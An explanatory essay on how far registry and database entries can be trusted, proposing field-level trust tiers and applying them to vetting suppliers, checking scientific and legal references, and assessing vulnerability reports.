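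### What an empty search is worth

Truth discovery has a more basic problem with invented things. It chooses between conflicting answers, such as two employers for the same researcher, but the records of an invented thing may all agree. Every database that lists an invented firm may give the same address, because the fraudster supplied it and nobody else had any reason to supply another.

The only discrepancy may be that some databases don't list the firm. Whether its absence counts as evidence depends on how many genuine firms those databases cover. Take the same 800 genuine and 200 fake firms, and two registers that each list 5% of the fakes. One lists 99% of the genuine firms and the other only half.

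| | 99% coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine firms missing | 8 | 400 |
| Fake firms missing | 190 | 190 |
| Chance that a missing firm is genuine | 4% | 68% |

An empty result from the register with 99% coverage is a strong warning, while the same result from the less complete register should only lower the customer's confidence from 80% to 68%. A customer who doesn't know the coverage can't tell which conclusion to draw. Finding an entry in the less complete register is still good evidence. That register lists 400 genuine firms and only 10 fakes, so a listed firm has a 98% chance of being genuine.

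Whether a registry's coverage is complete enough also depends on what the user wants to know. Companies House creates UK companies by registering them, so a business that has never been on its register has never been one of these companies. But a plumber who works as a sole trader doesn't need to register there, so a missing entry is no reason to suspect fraud.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* uses a cautious rule to check claims against Freebase. If Freebase lists a person's nationality, the rule treats any other nationality as false, and if Freebase lists none, it treats the claim as unknown. The rule assumes that if Freebase lists any answer to a question, it lists them all. That works fairly well for dates of birth but badly for children, because a person can have several and Freebase may list only one.

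The rule could settle only 26% of the 2.8 billion facts. It would also not help with most synthetic records, because a database with no entry for an invented person has no nationality or birthplace to contradict the claims about them. But treating everything missing from the database as false would wrongly reject a great many real people and firms.

### Trust by default or on evidence

Most people who consult a register don't know its coverage or how many fakes get in. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether these people may believe what they find there anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces one side of the argument to Thomas Reid, an 18th-century Scottish philosopher. Reid thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe each other, and that even great liars tell the truth far more often than they lie. On his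 view, people may rely on testimony much as they rely on eyesight, unless they have reason to doubt it.

The philosopher Tyler Burge defends the Acceptance Principle. As Herbert (2025) explains it in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, a person may accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to, even if they can't explain what justifies this trust.

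Hume thought testimony deserved trust only because experience shows that reports usually match the facts. He attributed this match to people's memory, their inclination to tell the truth and their shame at being caught lying. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, asks for more specific evidence that this particular speaker is trustworthy on this occasion. She calls the default right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

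Fricker doesn't ask anyone to prove that testimony is reliable in general, which she thinks is probably impossible because children have to trust adults before they can learn enough to check anything. Testimony also varies too much for a general judgment of its reliability to be much use. A friend may be very reliable about their own taste in music but much less so about politics, just as a register may be reliable about a company's existence but useless about its assets.

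Default trust seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger about anything. Requiring evidence seems to mean that young children can't justifiably believe their parents and a traveller can't justifiably follow a stranger's directions. Some philosophers therefore prefer a mixed view, in which the speaker must in fact be reliable but the listener needs only modest grounds for trust.

People are also bad at the monitoring that Fricker recommends. In experiments that Herbert describes, participants who watch short clips and try to tell lies from truths do only slightly better than chance. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) concludes that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. But these experiments mainly test whether people can spot a liar from voice and behaviour, and a registry entry has neither. A reader can still check whether the entry makes sense.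 For example, an entry that shows a supposedly dormant company with hundreds of millions in the bank is suspicious no matter who filed it.

Herbert argues that monitoring is unnecessary if all that matters is forming mostly true beliefs. Most speakers are honest, because lying can bring guilt, resentment and a damaged reputation. He compares listening to them with drawing from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. Someone who wants a red marble can draw blindfolded and will usually get one.

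Easy forgery is like adding blue marbles to the jar. If someone adds another 90, a blind draw produces a red one less than half the time. The social pressures that Herbert describes also weaken, because a fraudster can abandon an anonymous account and open another without losing a reputation. Herbert accepts that the reliability of trust depends on its environment, so his argument gives little support to default trust in a registry that anyone can fill with fakes.

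Burge's principle can accommodate this, because learning that false records can easily enter a registry is a good reason not to trust it. But Herbert interprets Burge as counting only reasons available to the person. The Which? members who wrongly thought Companies House checked identity documents might therefore have been entitled to trust its entries, even though their ignorance did not protect them. This may be a fair way to judge blame, but it is poor guidance for anyone designing a system that consults the register.

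Hume's approach gives more useful guidance. A registry's past accuracy is good evidence about new entries only while the conditions behind it last. A track record from years when forging an entry took days may be weak evidence once a program can forge one in seconds. Fricker's approach also requires the user to have evidence about how this kind of entry is checked. That evidence will usually come from the operator, so it is also testimony, but the operator normally has less reason to lie about its procedures than a fraudster has to lie about a bank balance.

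Some philosophers think that fakes can do damage even when nobody believes one. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that someone who watches a genuine recording, but could easily have watched a sophisticated fake instead, forms a true belief that is too lucky to count as knowledge. *Real Fakes* also argues that fakes can interfere with knowledge without causing a false belief. By this standard, a few good forgeries might undermine knowledge from a whole collection, even though a few among millions of entries hardly affect the odds unless users are likely to encounter them. The odds are the better guide for deciding whether to send a firm money.

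A person who trusts Companies House by default still has grounds to believe only that someone filed a set of accounts. To believe the balance sheet, they also have to trust the filer, who may be a stranger who wants their money. Hume listed a witness's interest in the claim among the ordinary reasons to suspect them.

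## Sorting reference sources into tiers of trust

A customer who finds a firm in a register rarely knows what share of fake firms gets listed, so they can't tell how much the entry should raise their confidence. A grade that shows what somebody checked can serve as a rough substitute for that figure. Some databases in genetics, biology and finance already grade their entries, and Wikipedia editors and intelligence services grade their sources.

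### What the existing schemes grade

ClinVar, a US government database, collects laboratories' judgments on whether a genetic variant causes disease. Each classification has zero to four gold stars.

| Stars | What earns them |
|---|---|
| 4 | The classification comes from a practice guideline |
| 3 | It comes from an expert panel |
| 2 | Several submitters agree and have supplied their criteria, with evidence or a public contact |
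| 1 | A single submitter has supplied these, or several have but they disagree |
| 0 | The submitter gave no criteria, or no classification |

The stars describe how someone reached a classification, which is only indirect evidence that it is right. One star can mean that only one laboratory submitted a classification or that laboratories disagree, and only the accompanying text shows which. Two stars require laboratories to agree but not to use independent evidence, so two laboratories that relied on the same mistaken paper could earn them.

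Three stars, the expert-panel rating, involve much more scrutiny. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, describes the rules for panels run by ClinGen, a programme that assesses genetic evidence. The rules cover members' training, conflicts of interest and the re-evaluation of old decisions. However, *Benchmarking of variant pathogenicity prediction methods using a population genetics approach* compared the star groups on a population-genetics measure of harm and found that benign variants differed clearly from variants of uncertain effect in the groups with fewer stars, but not in the expert-panel group. Panels may simply take on harder cases, but the result is a reason not to assume that more stars always mean cleaner data.

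UniProt, a database of proteins, grades both entries and the statements in them. According to UniProt's *User Manual* (2025), an entry is "reviewed" if a curator has examined it and "unreviewed" if only software has annotated it. Individual statements can also carry a code for the type of evidence, often with its source. The manual's sample entry, for an immune-system enzyme called granzyme A, cites four papers for what the enzyme does and a pattern-matching rule for its family, but gives no evidence code for where in the cell it is found. In a note, a curator warns that part of one published sequence closely resembles the rat version. The single label "reviewed" covers all of this. A separate line, which would be useful in most registries, grades the evidence that the protein exists at all.

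The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system, which gives companies codes for financial transactions, grades whole records. Manolova (2026), in *Transforming Data into Opportunities*, describes three levels:

- **Fully corroborated** (87.64% of records at the end of February 2026): the code's issuer has matched every item, such as the name and address, with a public authority's data.
- **Partially corroborated** (3.86%): the issuer could not match at least one item.
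- **Entity-supplied only** (8.5%): no public source is available, so the issuer has reviewed only what the company sent.

Full corroboration is only as reliable as the authority's own checks. If a company files a false address with a register that publishes it without checking, and then gives the LEI issuer the same address, the two will match.

English Wikipedia's list of frequently disputed sources is much coarser. Editors discuss a publication and place it in one of five categories, from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". They can split a rating by subject or date. For example, they rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020 but generally unreliable since November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

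The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses, grades the source and the statement separately. A letter from A to E rates how reliable the source has been, and a number from 1 to 5 rates how credible the statement is in light of other information. A report marked A5 comes from an excellent source but looks improbable. An F or a 6 means that the officer cannot judge, so a new source gets an F instead of a bad mark. ClinVar's stars lack this distinction. According to ClinGen's *Review Status*, a submission that ClinVar has flagged gets zero stars, the same as one that merely lacks criteria.

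### Whether people and programs heed the grades

Wikipedia's editors seem to act on their list of sources rated by reliability. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) tracked references to 54 websites in the list's two lowest categories. Once a site was on the list, the median time before an editor removed a reference to it fell by more than two-thirds. The share of articles citing these sites fell from 0.95% before the list began in 2018 to 0.17% in March 2022.

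Editors tend to list sites that already annoy them, so they would have removed some of these references anyway. But the share of articles citing sites on a well-known outside list of unreliable news sources stayed at 0.65%, which suggests that Wikipedia's own list made a difference. Wikipedia's list covered only 356 sites in September 2021. Baigutanova and colleagues left the Daily Mail and The Sun out of their main analysis because editors kept arguing about them.

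The Admiralty code influences its users too, though not very consistently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed combinations of grades to 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people. Participants rated information as more accurate and said they would be more likely to use it when either the source or the statement had a higher grade. But earlier research they review found that officers usually assign matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, which defeats much of the purpose of grading source and statement separately. In a 1975 study, US army captains interpreted the grades ambiguously or inconsistently across two tasks in a third of cases.

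Ordinary software can follow a grade exactly. *Automating ACMG variant classifications with BIAS-2015 v2.1.1* (Eisenhart, Brickey and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that classifies genetic variants. It gives the most weight to ClinVar entries from guidelines and expert panels, less to disputed ones, and none to entries without criteria. When it looks for similar variants as evidence, it also skips ClinVar's entry for the variant it is classifying, so that the entry can't support itself. Eisenhart and colleagues report that the program outperformed an older one on most measures, but they did not test how much of the gain came from using the grades.

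Other software uses ClinVar's entries as ground truth whatever their grade. *Enhancing missense variant classification in predicted intrinsically disordered regions* tested a machine-learning model on 421 variants, of which 292 had one star or no criteria and only 29 had three stars. The study did report accuracy separately for each group, so readers can see how the model performed on the better-checked variants.

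Language models are much less predictable. Earlier experiments found that models tend to prefer official-looking sources but can be swayed by repetition. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed, along with each source's record of past accuracy. They then swapped the two records and measured how often the model's choice followed the better record.

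| Model | Recognised the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap | Change when the reports became independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |

All four models could identify the source with the better record when asked, but that record did not affect Qwen's choices. GPT-6 Sol chose the source with the better record every time, but its choices barely depended on whether the reports were independent, which could leave it open to circular confirmation. An explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of the swap by 39 points in one model and 47 in another, but a smaller model showed no comparable change.

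Asking a model to decide for itself which sources to trust may achieve little. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, treats all documents as equally reliable. Adding a step in which a model first assessed each document's trustworthiness raised the score on a test of truthful answers only from 85.03 to 85.19.

It is therefore safer for a developer to have an ordinary program enforce the grade, as Eisenhart's does, by removing or restricting weak entries before they reach the language model, than to rely on including the grade in the prompt.

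### Why the field is the right unit

A single trust grade for a whole website is too coarse for most registries. For example, any single grade for Companies House's website would be far too low for a company's registration or far too high for its accounts.

Grading whole records has the same problem on a smaller scale. The label "partially corroborated" on an LEI record shows that the issuer failed to match something, but not whether it was the company's name or a minor detail of its structure. According to *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype*, by December 2025 ClinVar submitters had wrongly linked more than 60% of the variants in one gene, APOB, to both abnormally high and abnormally low cholesterol. A laboratory can be right that a variant is harmful and still name the wrong disease, so a good grade for the classification shouldn't extend to the disease.

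The natural unit to rate for trust is the field, a single item in a record such as a director's name or the software version a flaw affects. Wikipedia's editors similarly agreed that a database of hate symbols was reliable for whether a symbol exists and for simple facts about it, but not for more complex details such as its history.

Grading every field need not take much work, because an operator normally applies the same check to all fields of one type. A register of five million companies might need only a few dozen default grades, plus individual marks for the exceptions.

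### A proposal for four tiers

Five questions can set the grade of a field:

- **Who asserted it?** It could be the body that created the fact, the registry's operator, a filer with something to gain, or a program that copied it from elsewhere.
- **What did the operator check, and when?** A passport check says nothing about a balance sheet, and a check from 2019 may say little about who runs a company now.
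- **Who answers for a falsehood?** A named person who risks a fine has more reason to be careful than someone with a disposable account.
- **How fast does the operator correct errors?** MITRE withdrew the fabricated SQLite flaws within four days, while a preprint server kept one of the bixonimania papers up for almost two years.
- **Can the user inspect the thing itself?** Anyone can read open-source code or a published ruling, but hardly anyone can look inside a company's bank account.

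The scheme below is an untested proposal. It borrows field-level grades from UniProt, named checks from the LEI system and the option of "cannot judge" from the Admiralty code. A field's trust tier depends on who asserted it and what the operator checked. If nobody answers for errors, if corrections are slow or if inspection is impossible, the user should ask for more evidence before relying on the field.

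| Trust tier | Reliance it justifies | What would justify more | When to withhold judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Constitutive entries, and original documents from the issuing body** (a company's registration, a court's own copy of a ruling) | Full reliance on the fact that the body created, and on what the document says | Separate checks of any other claims in the document | The user can't trace the copy to the issuing body, or the body has withdrawn it |
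| **2. Reported entries that the operator checked** (a director's verified identity) | Ordinary decisions that depend on exactly what the operator checked | Inspection of the thing itself, or confirmation from someone independent of the filer | The check is undated or out of date, its scope is unclear, or somebody disputes the entry |
| **3. Reported entries published as filed** (most company accounts, the claims in a preprint) | Belief that somebody filed this, and a lead to follow | Confirmation from a person who would know and did not file it, such as the named auditor | The filer gains from being believed and no outside evidence exists |
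| **4. Inferred or copied entries** (a Google Scholar entry created from a reference, a scanner's copy of a vulnerability) | A hint about where to look | Finding the original, whose tier then applies | Nobody can find the original |

One document can contain information from several tiers. The court opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* belongs in tier 1 as a record of what the lawyers submitted, but the invented decision in its appendix does not. The bixonimania papers were in tier 1 as proof that someone had posted two papers, but the patients and disease they described were in tier 3.

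Agreement between copied records never justifies a higher tier of trust. UniProt, for example, automatically transfers information from reviewed entries to similar unreviewed ones, which is helpful as long as nobody counts the resulting agreement as independent confirmation.

A low tier can become a penalty for being small, poor or unusual. Manolova explains that LEI records marked "entity-supplied only" usually belong to organisations that don't have to register with a public authority, or whose information the law keeps private. *Actionable genetic variants in 4,198 Scottish participants from the Orkney and Shetland founder populations* notes that a variant with few ClinVar submissions is often simply rare. A rule that ignored everything below two stars would therefore work worst for patients with unusual variants.

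An unchecked entry and an entry that has failed a check therefore need different labels. When a source is in a low tier, the user should ask for other evidence and accept whatever the source can reasonably provide. For example, a firm in a country without a public online register could send its original certificate, and the buyer could confirm it with the office that issued it. Small firms would still have more work than large ones, but users can reduce it by asking for extra evidence only when a mistake would be serious.

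### How much checking an action needs

The same entry can be good enough for one action and far too weak for another. A simple rule compares what the user would lose by acting on a false claim with what they would gain by acting on a true one:

required odds that the claim is true = loss if it is false ÷ gain if it is true

Much weaker evidence is acceptable when most of the damage from a mistake can be undone. Suppose a business would save £500 by switching to a new supplier but has to pay £10,000 in advance. If the supplier is fake, the business loses that money, so it needs odds of more than 20 to 1 that the supplier is real, or about 95% confidence. If a card company would refund £9,000 of the loss, the required odds fall to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

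A buyer who is 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) could therefore pay by card without further checks. Before making an irreversible transfer, the same buyer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 5.

These figures also limit how much the buyer should spend on checking. A perfect check would let the buyer order only from genuine suppliers, for an average gain of £400 (80% of £500). Without a check, paying by card gains £200 on average (80% of £500, minus 20% of £1,000), so the check is worth at most £200. With an irreversible transfer, the buyer's best choice without a check is not to order, so a perfect check is worth up to £400. Real checks are imperfect, so they are worth less. These amounts easily justify a ten-minute phone call but not hiring a forensic accountant.

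Some harms, such as injury to a patient, are hard to include in this sum. For these, a fixed minimum, such as never changing a treatment based only on tier 3 or 4 evidence, makes more sense than an average.

### An agent vetting a supplier

Suppose a British business asks an AI agent to find a cheaper supplier of office furniture and pay the deposit. The agent finds a promising company and looks it up.

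| Field | Tier | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Registration under this name and number | 1 | The company exists in law |
| Director's identity, marked as verified | 2 | A person of this name completed an identity check |
| Director's identity, not marked | 3 | Somebody filed this name |
| Registered address | 3 | Somebody filed this address |
| Accounts | 3 | Somebody filed these figures |
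| The same details in a business directory | 4 | The directory may have copied the register |

The agent still doesn't know whether the person who sent the quotation is connected to the company. A fraudster can put a real company's name and registration number on an invoice with their own bank details, and everything the agent looked up would match the register. So the agent, or a member of staff, should contact the company through a phone number or website that did not come from the quotation. For a large deposit, the agent could also ask the auditor named in the accounts whether the accounts are genuine.

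Solicitors Journal's *Companies House and the architecture of financial crime* predicts that professionals will now have to check whether directors have verified their identities, and ask why if they haven't. The question is fair, but the reason will often be innocent. An unverified director is enough reason to withhold judgement and pay by a refundable method, but not to report the company for fraud.

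A verified director can also give false security. Solicitors Journal calls the appearance of legitimacy "one of the most powerful tools in organised crime", and notes that a registered company, a bank account and a professional address all contribute to it. Anyone can get a genuine tier 1 entry by registering a company, so fraudsters already have them. This does little harm as long as the agent concludes only that the company exists.

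In the £10,000 example, if the agent automatically pays any invoice below a fixed amount without a check, fraudsters who discover the limit will send invoices just below it. The buyer's 80% starting confidence would then be much too high for invoices of that size. Checking a random share of small payments would help, as would capping the total that the agent may send to new suppliers in a week. The agent also needs permission to stop, and should hand the decision to a person if it can't confirm the bank details, rather than choose the account that looks most likely to be right.

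### A writer checking a reference

For a scientific paper, the best first step is to follow the DOI to the publisher's page and compare the title and authors with those in the reference. If they match and the article is there, the work exists and the writer has a tier 1 document. The same page should show any retraction notice. An entry that Google Scholar marks only as a "citation" belongs in tier 4, however many papers cite it.

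Legal citations can be harder to check. Susannah Tredwell, a law librarian who often has to find cases that lawyers can't, starts by assuming that the citation contains an error. She explains in *Does This Case Really Exist?* that she tries several databases and searches by both the parties' names and the citation. If that fails, she looks for other decisions or books that mention the case, then asks the lawyer where the citation came from. If a client sent it, she thinks it's much more likely that AI invented it.

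That last question deserves wider use. It costs almost nothing, and the answer changes the starting odds before anyone opens a database.

Tredwell's other test, which treats several references to a case as proof that it exists, is riskier. It works well for the old, unreported decisions she often looks for, but courts have now cited invented cases in their own rulings, so recent references may all come from the same fabrication. References from before chatbots became common are much stronger evidence, particularly if a judge discusses the facts of the case.

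Rules of thumb can also flag real cases as fake. Canadian courts began to use neutral citations, which don't depend on any publisher, in the late 1990s. Tredwell therefore suggests that a neutral citation with an earlier date is a sign that AI invented the case. A reader replied that Alberta's appeal court has neutral citations for some older decisions, including one from 1979. A program that applied Tredwell's rule automatically would have rejected that case.

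Sometimes the original exists but the writer can't afford to see it. Many American rulings never appear in printed law reports, and lawyers cite them by a number from Westlaw, a subscription database. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that an opponent without a subscription may not be able to tell whether such a ruling is real. The lawyer who raised this complaint had filed invented citations himself and could have used Westlaw at a nearby law library, but Practice Source thinks he had a point. It suggests that Westlaw should let anyone verify a number for free, and that trial courts should require lawyers to attach copies of unpublished rulings, as the federal appeals courts already do.

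Attaching a copy shifts the work of obtaining the ruling from the reader to the person who relies on it. That seems fair, since a lawyer who has read the ruling already has it. But an attached copy comes from an interested party, and ChatGPT can write a convincing fake ruling on request, as it did with Varghese. The copy counts as tier 1 only once someone has matched it with the court's own record.

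The writer still has to read the relevant passage to see whether it supports the claim. How much more checking to do depends on where the text will appear. A blogger can delete a doubtful reference the next day, but a published paper's reference list soon spreads to indexes that its authors don't control. If the writer still can't trace a reference, they should leave it out, without needing to decide whether someone made it up.

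### A security team reading a new vulnerability record

A CVE number is a constitutive entry only in a narrow sense. When a numbering authority publishes one, the number exists and refers to a particular report, but the flaw the report describes may not exist. The description is in tier 3 if the authority published it without contacting the software's maker, as MITRE did with the SQLite reports. It moves to tier 2 if the maker has reproduced the flaw, or if the maker is the numbering authority and checked the report itself, because makers rarely gain from inventing flaws in their own products. Copies in scanners and other databases, including any severity scores they repeat, are in tier 4.

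Withholding judgement has a different cost here than it does with a supplier. A buyer who waits loses a small saving, but a security team that waits may leave a real flaw open to attackers. The team can respond by separating actions that are easy to undo from those that aren't:

- **Straight away, on tier 3 or 4 evidence:** find out which systems use the software, and limit outside access to the most exposed ones if that won't interrupt important work.
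- **Within hours:** look for the maker's own statement, and check whether the function or line named in the report exists in the stated version.
- **Only after confirmation from the maker or from the code:** rewrite working code, shut down an essential service or tell customers that they are at risk.

Installing the maker's latest official release is often sensible even if the report turns out to be false, provided the team can restore the old version. Letting an AI agent write its own fix is much riskier, as Berger warned.

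The second step isn't always possible. A team can't inspect the code of closed-source software, and a small company may have nobody who can read open-source code. Such a company should look for a finding from someone who examined the code, as the Fedora maintainer did with the SQLite reports, and should also search under related CVE numbers.

Strong evidence of an attack should override the tiers. If the team sees someone exploiting the flaw on its own network, it doesn't need the maker to confirm that the flaw exists.

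### What registries could do to make tiers usable

Users can sort entries into tiers only if operators reveal which checks they have made. Each LEI record lists the authority the issuer consulted and the company's number there, so anyone can repeat the comparison. Other registries could similarly record who checked each field, against what, and when. They need to include this information in the data that programs download as well as on the web page.

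Publishing this information takes far less work than checking every field. UniProt shows how an operator can be both quick and careful. It releases computer-annotated entries without waiting for a curator, but keeps them in a separate section with a different label, so they don't lower the quality of the reviewed section. A company register could likewise accept accounts within minutes and mark them "published as filed".

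A "Verified" label at the top of a company's page makes people likely to trust everything below it, while "identity checked on 3 March 2026" beside a director's name is much harder to misread. Before introducing a label, an operator could ask a few hundred users what they think it covers. If a third of them believe that someone has audited the accounts, the label needs rewriting.

**Version history** lets a user see when a claim first appeared and how it changed. UniProt, for example, archives every version of every entry. Such a history can help users detect circular confirmation by showing that an encyclopedia made a claim before the newspaper it now cites did.

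**Withdrawal notices** have to reach everyone who holds a copy of the record. UniProt publishes lists of deleted entry numbers, which a program can check against the entries it holds. The lists also let users tell a deleted entry from one that never existed. A notice should also give the real reason for the withdrawal in a standard form, such as "fabricated", "mistaken" or "out of date". SSRN cited plagiarism when it removed the papers with invented authors, which would not have been enough because it doesn't disclose the fabrication.

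A list doesn't help if the people who hold copies never read it. Each copy could include the original's number and the date the two were last compared. Programs could then reject any copy that hasn't been refreshed within a set period, perhaps a day for vulnerabilities and a month for company details. If a model has already been trained on the entry, the developer's only option is to have it look up the current version before answering.

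**Quarantine** is useful while the operator investigates a dispute. ClinVar's flagged status and the unlinked citations in legal databases are partial versions of it. A quarantined entry would stay visible, with the reason for the dispute, but would not add to citation counts, pass a lookup or appear in automatic downloads as an ordinary record.

People would abuse this. A business could dispute a competitor's entry just before a contract award, and one man has already used a single account to file 800 false forms at Companies House. Operators could limit the damage by requiring evidence, identifying the complainant and setting a short deadline, after which the entry returns to its old status unless the evidence holds up. Vulnerability databases need extra care, because hiding a real flaw for a week could be worse than displaying a false one.

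Forgers will target the highest tiers of any scheme that people trust. Stricter checks make forgery harder, but they also make a successful forgery more valuable. The fake reviewers on OpenReview, for example, were useful because most had verified university addresses.

Operators can't keep out every synthetic record, but they can measure how many get through in each tier by checking random samples and submitting invented entries as tests, as long as those entries never reach the public. If one in twenty invented directors passes the identity check, the operator should publish that figure beside the explanation of the label. Professional fraudsters have probably worked it out already, and buyers could use it to decide how much more checking to do.
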